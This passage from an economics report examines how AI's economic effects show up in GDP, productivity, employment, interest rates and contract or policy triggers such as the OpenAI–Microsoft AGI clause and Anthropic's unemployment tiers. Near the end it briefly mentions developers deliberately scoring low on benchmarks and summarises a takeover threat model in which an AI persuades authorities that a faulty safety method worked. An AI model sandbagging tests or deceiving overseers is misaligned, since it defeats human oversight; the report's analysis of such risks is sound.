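BEA's second estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 4.3 percent, is higher than the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario, but it covers only three months. If yearly growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points, and each year is independent, it would take about 15 years of data to show that a lasting rise from 2.5 to 3.5 percent was not chance. A jump to 10 percent would stand out after one year, though its cause might still be unclear.

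Building data centres raises GDP before anyone uses them, but it boosts growth only while spending on them keeps rising (see Section 1). If the United States spends an extra $300 billion on data centres in one year and makes all the equipment itself, GDP rises by about 1 percent. If spending stays at that new level the following year, it adds nothing to that year's growth.

Growth accounting deals with part of this problem by separating the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity. It counts a data centre as capital while firms use it, instead of crediting the whole cost to growth in the year they build it. These are BEA's figures for average yearly growth, with each source's contribution in percentage points:

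| | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.28 | 2.68 |
| From labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| From capital | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| From total factor productivity | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The faster growth after 2021 came entirely from labour, which is the opposite of what widespread replacement of workers should produce. But the figures end in 2024, and the recovery from the pandemic probably explains much of the increase in labour.

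Output per hour grew by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2019 to late 2025, compared with 2.1 percent since 1947, according to Anthropic. But Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found that it has risen notably above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. A few industries account for most of the gains. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but AI adoption explains little of the change in the national total.

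Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, looked for AI's effect by comparing industries. They called an industry AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for the share of firms using AI in 2022. The cut-off was only 7.1 percent, so nearly all the firms in an AI-intensive industry might not have used it. They then compared how growth changed after 2021 in AI-intensive industries and in the others:

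| Average yearly growth | AI-intensive, to 2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–2023 | Others, to 2021 | Others, 2022–2023 | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.75% | 2.01% | 0.47% | −0.41% | 2.15 points |
| Output per hour | 2.91% | 2.99% | 1.24% | 0.02% | 1.30 points |

The last column is the estimated gain associated with AI. Growth in output per hour hardly changed in AI-intensive industries, and over 90 percent of the 1.30 points comes from a slowdown in the other industries. For total factor productivity, the slowdown accounts for about 40 percent of the estimate. The method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have followed their earlier trends apart from shocks that affected them equally. This assumption is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when the economy was still adjusting after the pandemic.

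The results also depend on which year's survey defines the AI-intensive group. Using AI adoption in 2018 instead of 2022 adds finance and insurance to the group and removes education. The estimated gain in total factor productivity then falls from 2.15 to 0.91 points a year and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate that AI-intensive industries used less labour, given their earlier trends, holds under both definitions. Highfill and Samuels describe their results as preliminary and don't claim to have measured AI's effect directly.

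Using another year of data, BEA found that total factor productivity grew faster in nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries than in the whole economy between 2021 and 2024. BEA does not claim that AI was the cause. Some of these industries, such as data processing and software publishing, also produce AI, so a boom in AI sales could raise their productivity figures even if AI saved their customers no work.

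A poster of Bureau of Labor Statistics research, published by the National Academies, compares 59 industries by the share of their tasks that could be done in less than half the time with language models. From 2021 to 2024, output per hour grew much faster in industries with a larger share of these tasks. The link with total factor productivity was positive but not statistically significant. These industries had also acquired more capital per worker, so better equipment could explain part of the faster growth in output per hour.

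Prices give the best sign that AI is lowering costs. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels found that AI-intensive industries charged less, and that lower labour and materials costs explained part of the difference. This is the pattern we would expect from businesses like the accountancy firm that cut its fees, but it is still a correlation.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

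Economy-wide averages could hide automation that affects only one group. Entry-level workers are a natural group to check, because AI may be able to do many of the simpler tasks employers give them. The evidence is mixed, and Karger and colleagues review much of it.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that after generative AI became widespread, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations changed little. Wages in these jobs rose, which could mean firms were using fewer but more experienced people.

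Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, where they could also see which firms had adopted AI, but adoption explained little of the decline. If AI were replacing these workers directly, firms that used it should have cut their junior staff more than firms that didn't. Employers might have hired fewer young people because demand was weaker or because they expected to adopt AI later. New firms built around AI could also have taken customers from firms that never adopted it, as in the tax-return example in Section 4.

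In their main estimate, by contrast, Highfill and Samuels found that employment of workers under 25 rose relative to that of workers aged 25 to 44 in AI-intensive industries, though the younger workers' relative pay fell. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 13 percent decline. Industry data combine a bank's programmers, tellers and cleaners, so a fall in the number of junior programmers may not show up in the total. The data also end in 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and the result is no longer statistically significant when industries are grouped by their AI use in 2018.

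The Danish results fit the AI explanation when broken down by occupation and age group, but not when broken down by firm, which makes them the most useful warning for anyone measuring automation. To show that AI replaced young workers, researchers would need to track hiring, pay and AI use in the same firms, along with the new competitors those firms face. Some policy plans use a national unemployment rate as a threshold, but that rate includes none of this information.

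### What interest rates can show in advance

The statistics discussed so far describe what has already happened. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that bond prices should give an early sign of transformative AI, because bond prices depend partly on what investors expect.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die in an AI catastrophe also have less reason to save. Both expectations should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In the standard model, without uncertainty:

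real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth in consumption

Here *γ* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives a real rate of 31 percent. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.6 percent, so investors didn't consider rapid growth close to certain.

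But low rates can't rule out a modest chance of transformative AI. Suppose investors think there is a 10 percent chance that growth will become so fast that a dollar paid in 30 years will be worth almost nothing to them. That possibility lowers the price of a 30-year bond by at most 10 percent, which adds at most about 0.35 percentage points to its yearly return. A 50 percent chance would add at most 2.3 points. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can move real rates by 0.35 points.

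High interest rates would also be ambiguous, because they could reflect expected growth, expected catastrophe, or companies borrowing heavily to build data centres that later prove unprofitable. Rates could stay low during rapid automation if most people expected to lose their income and saved more, or if a few very wealthy people received most of the gains. Rates are therefore more useful for challenging the claim that markets expect an imminent growth explosion than for proving that one is coming.

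### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic data. He reasoned that if computing can replace other inputs well enough to cause such growth, several trends should appear first. Most had not appeared, and capital's share of income was rising so slowly that any explosive growth seemed about a century away.

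Four of the predictions can be compared with the recent American figures:

| Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | Total factor productivity growth fell from 0.66% a year in 1997–2021 to 0.60% in 2021–2024 |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Labour's share has fallen by roughly 10 percent in 25 years |
| Computing equipment and software contribute more to growth | Their contribution fell from 0.43 to 0.39 points a year between the same periods |
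| Spending shifts towards computing as it gets cheaper | Computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0% |

Only the change in labour's share fits the prediction, and it has other possible causes. The last row, which uses the figures from Section 2, is the most informative because it tests whether cheap computing can replace other inputs. So far it does not seem able to, and other tasks still hold back growth.

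AI could reverse the long decline in computing's share of income, because AI agents can choose many of the steps themselves, while older computers needed people to tell them what to calculate. This reversal could happen before overall growth rises much. A sustained increase in computing's share would therefore be a better early sign of explosive growth than one strong year of GDP, provided it came from sales of AI services and not just from building data centres.

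Economists may still take years to agree on what the figures mean. Syverson (2026) considers AI plausibly the newest general-purpose technology, like electricity and the computer before it, and notes that earlier ones eventually sped up productivity growth. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers seemed to be missing from the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels say economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology was contributing significantly to growth. During that time, BEA changed the statistics by introducing chained indexes and counting software as investment.

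Growth accounts for AI already come out more than a year after the year they cover. BEA published the 2024 figures in April 2026. If it keeps to that schedule, the 2026 figures will appear in spring 2028.

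## Contracts and policy plans that rest on economic measures

Most contracts and emergency policies can't wait more than a year for growth accounts, so they have usually relied on indicators available sooner, such as a company's profits or the unemployment rate. The best-known example, in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, lasted until April 2026.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money, implying that it would keep AGI for itself. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's Charter.

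Before October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, according to Ticong's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (2025). After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. It also couldn't use OpenAI's research to develop AGI by itself. According to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, the AGI clause was meant to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI.

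The $100 billion profit test comes from a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given investors. OpenAI and Microsoft hadn't disclosed the contract. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" its earliest investors were entitled to, or about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

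The reported test required only that AI be able to generate $100 billion in profit, so OpenAI could in principle have met it with a convincing forecast. Most retellings, including heise online's, leave out this detail and describe AI that generates the profit. The $100 billion was a total, not a yearly figure, and it came from the limit on early investors' returns, which had no connection to how much work AI could do.

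A company can earn that much without AGI. Microsoft made a profit of about $102 billion in the year to June 2025, mostly from ordinary software and cloud computing. A company with AGI might earn far less, if rivals had similar systems and competition pushed prices down to the cost of computing. When The Information published its report, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the clause couldn't have taken effect for years if it required actual profits. If a forecast was enough, the companies could have argued about it at any time.

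In October 2025 they took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The companies also reduced what depended on the verdict, and in April 2026 they rewrote the terms again:

| What Microsoft received | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
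|---|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not covered in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

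The panel protected Microsoft from a false declaration, but it couldn't act until OpenAI made a declaration. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't name the panel's members, describe the evidence they would need, or set a deadline for their decision. A slow decision could have been expensive for OpenAI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share of revenue at 20 percent. If OpenAI's revenue had been $50 billion a year, each year of delay would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft. As the owner of about 27 percent of OpenAI, Microsoft would have borne part of that cost, but it would still have gained overall.

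On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it hadn't changed. They dropped both on 27 April. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later confirmed that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

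The new terms depend on dates and on the total paid, both of which an accountant can check. The cap also partly replaces the old clause. If better AI makes OpenAI's revenue grow faster, its payments reach the cap and stop sooner, without anyone having to decide whether the AI is AGI.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the companies didn't trust the AGI test. OpenAI said it wanted flexibility and certainty, and it also gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider, which it probably wanted anyway. But the companies could have changed the cloud terms and kept the panel. With billions of dollars at stake, they chose fixed dates instead, even though they had good lawyers and full access to the models.

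### What OpenAI's leaders have said since

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, as 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived was a personal opinion, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, notes that OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI.

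OpenAI's evidence for Astra consisted mainly of test scores in mathematics, science, coding, cybersecurity and computer use. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on computer-use tasks and took about 40 minutes for each, while its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Astra also scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems. Franzen warns that this score is hard to compare with other models' because the software around a model can greatly affect the result.

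These are large improvements in capability, but none of the scores measures a share of paid work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left its own test of economic work, GDPval, out of the launch materials. A high GDPval score wouldn't have shown that Astra meets the Charter's definition either, for the reasons in Section 3. Astra also completed none of Epoch AI's office tasks acceptably. Astra may or may not meet the definition, but OpenAI hasn't published evidence that it does.

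The newsletter Tech Trenches notes that Brockman's announcement came 129 days after the new contract, and suggests that money may explain the timing. The dates alone can't show that, since Astra was also much better than any model OpenAI had released by April. But the new contract did change the consequences of making such a claim. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with Microsoft's exclusive rights and revenue share at stake. Under the new contract, nobody had to check the September claim or pay anything because of it.

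### The Windfall Clause

A contract can base obligations on profits, so that no one has to decide whether AGI exists. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The amount would depend on the company's profits as a share of world output.

Their example works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket. If world output is $100 trillion a year, which is a little below the real figure, the brackets are:

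| Yearly profits as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profits in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $100 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $10 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits of $500 billion would give away 1 percent of $400 billion, or $4 billion. With profits of $2 trillion, it would give away $9 billion from the second bracket and $200 billion from the third, a total of about 10 percent of its profits.

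The brackets make small measurement errors fairly harmless. If a company near the first threshold understates its profits by $1 billion, it pays only $10 million less. Under the old OpenAI contract, by contrast, a single verdict would have ended the whole revenue share. Measuring profits against world output also keeps inflation from making the thresholds easier to reach, as it would have done with the fixed $100 billion threshold.

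The thresholds are a better guide to how concentrated AI's profits are than to how much AI has changed the economy. One company with profits of $10 trillion would give away $1.8 trillion, while ten companies with profits of $1 trillion each would give away a combined $90 billion. If competition passed nearly all of AI's benefits to customers, no company would owe anything.

A signed clause would need rules for profits held in subsidiaries and for companies that spend their earnings on new data centres, since depreciation on those would reduce recorded profits for years. It would also have to specify how to convert world output into dollars, because using purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, would raise the thresholds by about three quarters compared with market exchange rates. No major AI company seems to have signed such a clause.

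### Anthropic's unemployment tiers

Governments care about lost jobs even when AI companies aren't making much money. In *Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes matching American policy to the severity of AI's effect on jobs, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger:

| Tier | Unemployment | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans; wage insurance; training grants; easier licensing; tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy workers |
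| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits; help for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; more public jobs in fields such as care; possibly new taxes on AI or capital, a universal basic income or a public fund with stakes in AI |

Anthropic wants the first tier to begin now, so 5 percent describes the starting point and doesn't trigger anything. The investment accounts, for example, need years to grow before they can help anyone. At the second tier, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that control how fast firms displace workers. It wants these to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. At the third tier, it lists ideas for taxes and redistribution but says it isn't ready to recommend specific ones.

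Anthropic says it chose unemployment because people understand it, the government measures it regularly, and it directly reflects the health of the labour market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate every month, so policymakers would wait weeks for it instead of more than a year.

But the unemployment rate counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose 170 million people are in the labour force, 5 percent of them are unemployed, and AI displaces another 10 million. Unemployment rises to about 11 percent if they all look for new jobs, but only to 5.3 percent if they all stop looking for work. For this reason, Anthropic also wants governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income. It doesn't set thresholds for any of these, or say what should happen if they get worse while unemployment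 stays at 5 percent.

The tiers leave other questions open. A financial crisis pushed American unemployment to 10 percent in October 2009, so someone would have to judge whether AI had caused a similar rise before using the second tier's controls on displacement. "Historical peaks" could mean the 14.8 percent of April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent of 1933. Anthropic also doesn't specify how long unemployment would have to stay high.

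Anthropic recommends temporary support for a temporary shock and more permanent changes if demand for human labour has fallen for good. It warns that some policies that help in a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by tying people's incomes more closely to their jobs. Policymakers could not tell the two cases apart from an unemployment rate of 10 percent, at least for the first year or two.

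### Extended unemployment benefits

The United States already has an automatic trigger based on unemployment. Since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme has lengthened unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. Regular benefits last up to 26 weeks in most states, and the programme usually extends them by up to 13 weeks.

The main trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are claiming regular benefits. A state's average rate over 13 weeks must be at least 5 percent, and at least 20 percent higher than the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. States can also add a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate. That rate must average at least 6.5 percent over three months and be at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years.

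Anthropic says these triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Congress did so in 2008 and 2020. Much of the problem comes from the rules.

Averaging delays the extra benefits. If a state's insured rate jumps from 2 to 8 percent in one week and stays there, the 13-week average takes seven weeks to reach 5 percent. The extra benefits begin in the third week after that, about ten weeks after the jump. People who have just lost their jobs can still claim regular benefits, but anyone whose regular benefits run out during those ten weeks gets nothing.

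**States have different rules for when extra unemployment benefits begin.** Suppose two states both have an unemployment rate of 7 percent, up from 5 percent, and an insured unemployment rate of 3.5 percent. If only one has adopted the optional trigger, the extra benefits begin only there. States normally pay half the cost of these benefits, which gives them a reason not to adopt the trigger.

**The triggers can switch off while unemployment is still high.** If a state's unemployment rate rises to 9 percent and stays there, the optional trigger turns off after two years because the rate is no longer higher than before. This began to matter after the 2008 recession, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare the rate with three previous years instead of two. People also drop out of the insured rate when they use up their regular benefits, even if they haven't found work.

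Lasting displacement by AI would expose both faults. The insured rate also leaves out graduates who have never had a job, and Section 7's evidence of falling employment among young workers suggests these graduates may be affected first. Anthropic proposes making extensions automatic and uniform across states. It cites research showing that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the 2008 recession and the pandemic, so paying extended benefits for a few months too long may do less harm than starting them late.

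### Who gains from a wrong reading

The rules differ greatly in who reads the indicator and what that person or organisation has at stake:

| Rule | Indicator and threshold | Who decides | Delay | Who gains from an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Microsoft, before October 2025 | AGI, reportedly including the ability to earn about $100 billion | OpenAI's board | None once the board decided | OpenAI from a false alarm, Microsoft from a missed one |
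| OpenAI–Microsoft, October 2025 | AGI | OpenAI, then the panel | Not announced | The same, but OpenAI could no longer decide alone |
| OpenAI–Microsoft, April 2026 | Fixed dates and a total paid | Accountants | Almost none | OpenAI if its revenue is understated before the cap |
| Windfall Clause | Profits above 0.1%, 1% and 10% of world output | Auditors, or a court in a dispute | Months after the year ends | The company if profits are understated, recipients if they are overstated |
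| Anthropic's tiers | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above past peaks | Congress and government agencies | Weeks for the figure, longer for new laws | AI companies from a missed alarm at tiers 2 and 3, aid recipients from a false one |
| Extended Benefits | State unemployment, both high and rising | A formula in law | About ten weeks after a sudden jump | States from a missed alarm, jobless people from a false one |

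OpenAI's board had the clearest conflict of interest, because it could have ended its company's obligations by making a declaration itself. The panel was an improvement, but it would probably have relied on OpenAI for much of its evidence. Auditors of a windfall clause would also depend on the company's own accounts, though accounting rules and penalties for fraud limit how far a company can distort them.

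Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, since it sells AI and the second and third tiers of its plan could lead to limits on how firms use AI and to new taxes on it. Its choice of indicator reduces the problem, because unemployment figures come from a government survey of households, and AI companies can't easily influence the answers. Measures of AI use would show more directly whether AI was taking over people's work, and Anthropic wants AI companies to report more of that data. But the companies that hold the data would gain if the second tier started late.

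## Comparing indicators as triggers

The contracts and policies in Section 8 rely mainly on profits and unemployment, but at least eight kinds of indicator could serve as a trigger:

| Indicator | What it measures | Delay | Link to AI | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark automation rate | What AI can do in a test | Weeks after a model's release | Direct | AI developers |
| Usage share | How much work people hand to AI | Weeks for AI companies' logs, months for surveys | Direct in logs, self-reported in surveys | AI companies and employers |
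| AI revenue or profit | What customers pay, or what remains after costs | Weeks to months after the period ends | Direct, but many AI companies also sell other things | AI companies |
| Quality-adjusted AI output | AI output at constant prices | A year or more | Direct | Whoever chooses the price index |
| Consumer surplus | What AI is worth to users beyond what they pay | Months, for a new survey | Direct | Whoever designs the survey |
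| GDP growth | Change in recorded output | A month for the first estimate, years for the last | None | The government that publishes it |
| Labour share | Workers' part of national income | Months, with later revisions | None | Hard to distort |
| Unemployment | People without jobs who are looking for one | Weeks | None | Hard for companies, easier for states if the rate counts benefit claims |

If it matters whether AI caused the change, a trigger based on GDP growth, labour share or unemployment needs separate evidence of the cause. Nobody yet publishes a benchmark or an AI usage share that covers all paid work.

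### Five scenarios

Whether an alarm is false depends on the event the trigger should detect. Suppose the event is AI taking over at least a quarter of the paid work that people did in 2025. The next ten years could go in any of these ways:

- **High capability, slow adoption:** AI could do 60 percent of that work as cheaply as people, but employers have handed over only 5 percent.
- **Wide automation, collapsing prices:** AI does 30 percent of the work at a hundredth of the old cost. Displaced workers gradually find other jobs.
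- **Ordinary recession:** A financial crisis pushes unemployment to 10 percent, while AI does little of the work.
- **Free AI replaces paid services:** People use free AI to do for themselves 30 percent of the work they used to pay for. Displaced workers gradually find other jobs.
- **Investment boom:** Spending on data centres soars, but customers hand over little work.

The event happens only in the second and fourth scenarios. The table assumes no measurement error in any indicator. "Correct" means that the trigger fires when it should or does not fire when it should not.

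| Indicator and threshold | High capability, slow adoption | Wide automation, collapsing prices | Ordinary recession | Free AI replaces paid services | Investment boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: AI passes 25% of a sample of all paid work | False alarm | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Usage: employers report handing over 25% of work | Correct | Correct | Correct | Missed alarm | Correct |
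| AI revenue: 5% of GDP | Correct | Missed alarm | Correct | Missed alarm | False alarm if chipmakers count |
| Quality-adjusted AI output: doubles in a year | False alarm | Correct | False alarm | Correct | False alarm |
| Consumer surplus: 5% of GDP | Possible false alarm | Probable missed alarm | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| GDP growth: 10% a year | Correct | Missed alarm | Correct | Missed alarm | Correct |
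| Labour share: falls 5 points | Correct | Probable missed alarm | Correct | Probable missed alarm | Possible false alarm |
| Unemployment: 10% | Correct | Missed alarm | False alarm | Missed alarm | Correct |

AI revenue can stay low even when automation is widespread, because the automated work becomes so cheap. American wages total a little over $10 trillion a year, so 30 percent of paid work costs about $3 trillion. If AI did that work at a hundredth of the price, AI companies would earn about $30 billion a year from it, less than a fifth of the AI sales that Korinek and McKelvey assumed for 2025.

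GDP growth misses the same scenario because the gain is spread over ten years. Automating 30 percent of work multiplies output by about 1.43 (Section 7), which adds 3.6 percentage points a year and brings growth to about 5.7 percent. A threshold of 5 percent would catch this, but it would also have been crossed in 2021, when the American economy grew by about 6 percent as it recovered from the pandemic. A 5 percent threshold still wouldn't catch free AI replacing paid services, because those services drop out of GDP and recorded growth stays at about 2 percent.

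The trigger for quality-adjusted AI output fires in all five scenarios. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that each dollar bought 16 times as much AI output as a year earlier. At that rate, output would more than triple even if a recession cut AI spending by 80 percent. AI output at least doubled in 2025 on every price series in Section 5, so this trigger would already have fired.

Usage figures from employers miss the free services that AI provides, such as when an accountant's former customers do their own tax returns with a chatbot, because no employer hands any work to AI. AI companies' logs or household time diaries could record this use.

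Survey estimates of consumer surplus have the opposite weakness, because they can miss benefits from AI that people don't use themselves. If a family's accountant uses AI and halves the fee, the family is better off, but they wouldn't think of that fee when a survey asks how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots.

The unemployment trigger misses both scenarios in which AI takes over the work, because the displaced workers find other jobs. But if the purpose is to support people who have lost their income, the trigger should not fire in those scenarios. Similarly, the benchmark trigger's false alarm would be correct if the purpose were to set safety rules for very capable AI.

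### A missed alarm

Unemployment can also stay low when displaced workers don't find jobs. In the rapid-progress scenario that Karger and colleagues gave to economists, the median forecasts for 2050 were a participation rate of 55 percent and an unemployment rate of 6 percent. Employment follows from those two figures:

share of adults with a job = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

| | 2025 | 2050, rapid AI progress |
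|---|---|---|
| Participation | 62.6% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% |
| Adults with a job | 60.1% | 51.7% |

The United States has about 270 million adults, so a fall of 8.4 percentage points means 23 million fewer people in work. A trigger set at 10 percent unemployment would not be reached at any point during that fall.

In these forecasts, AI accounts for only about half of the fall in participation (Section 7). Karger and colleagues estimated that share by comparing the 55 percent with the 59.2 percent that the economists forecast for slow AI progress.

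If exactly half of the fall would have happened anyway, and unemployment would have stayed at 4 percent, then 56.4 percent of adults would have had jobs without rapid AI progress. AI would account for the remaining 4.7 points, or about 13 million people. If everyone who left the labour force because of AI had kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would have been about 12 percent and the trigger would have fired.

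*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a similar pattern. It sets out four scenarios, which it doesn't present as forecasts. Even in the one with major permanent job losses, unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, while labor force participation falls by 4. From the November 2026 rates, unemployment would reach 6 percent and about 5 percent of adults would no longer have jobs.

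The unemployment rate can improve while jobs disappear, as it did in November. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but unemployment fell to 4 percent because the labour force shrank by 178,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) adds that the labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. The decline isn't evidence of automation, since net immigration was close to zero and many people retire each year. But lasting displacement by AI could have much the same effect on the unemployment rate.

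### Who can move the number

A developer that wants credit for passing a benchmark threshold can train its model on the published tasks, while one that would owe money at the threshold can run the test with a small budget or a poor prompt. Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder to train on them but doesn't stop a developer from deliberately scoring low. Independent testers would need access to the developer's best model and enough money to use it properly.

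Employers also have reasons to distort what they report. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* quotes an executive at a recruiting firm who says companies have avoided blaming AI for layoffs for fear of a public backlash. But that may be changing as executives try to justify AI spending to shareholders. According to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*, New York's governor directed the state to add a box to layoff notices for employers to tick if AI was the cause. Employers would probably tick it less often if doing so led to a tax, and more often if it got their workers extra help.

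Governments can change an indicator too, as a dispute over Argentine securities shows. In 2005 Argentina issued securities that paid investors only in years when real GDP was above a set level and grew faster than a set rate. The Buenos Aires Herald's *GDP coupon case* puts the required growth for 2013 at 3.22 percent. In 2014 Argentina switched from measuring real GDP in 1993 prices to measuring it in 2004 prices. The new series put growth in 2013 at 2.92 percent, so Argentina didn't pay. Investors said growth had been high enough in the old series, which Argentina had stopped publishing.

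The contract had a formula for such a change, but the two sides disagreed about what the formula meant. A judge in London ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion, and Argentina lost its appeal in June 2024, more than ten years after the year in question. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) gives an even larger difference for 2008, when growth was 6.76 percent in 1993 prices but 3.10 percent in 2004 prices.

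The International Monetary Fund had asked for the new prices, and the courts didn't have to decide whether Argentina had acted in bad faith. But each country chooses when to update its prices, so a government that owes money when growth is high has a reason to choose a time that helps it avoid paying. AI could make this problem worse, because Korinek and McKelvey's upper limit for the effect of better AI price indexes on American growth in 2025 was 4 percentage points, about as large as the gap in Argentina's 2008 figures.

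A state can lower its insured unemployment rate by shortening its regular benefits, because people leave the count when those benefits run out (Section 8). This makes the state's trigger for extended benefits less likely to fire, whether or not the state intends it. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop paying after 12 weeks, less than half the usual limit.

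### When GDP moves too late

For some decisions, even an accurate growth figure would come too late. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He was concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI.

The argument is that faster growth would come some time after AI gained the abilities that cause it. The point of no return would also follow from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different ones and after a different delay. Anyone who expects the two to happen at the same time therefore has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match.

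Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first:

- Speeding up the world economy may require AI that is cheaper than people in many jobs. A political faction could make use of a single very capable system that costs a million dollars a day.
- New products need factories, testing and customers, which can take years. A political or military takeover might be quicker.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves instead of selling it.
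- A dangerous AI system might not need to defeat anyone. It might only need to persuade the authorities that a faulty safety method had worked.

Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't accelerate much until about 1850. A trigger based on world GDP would not have fired during most of the conquest.

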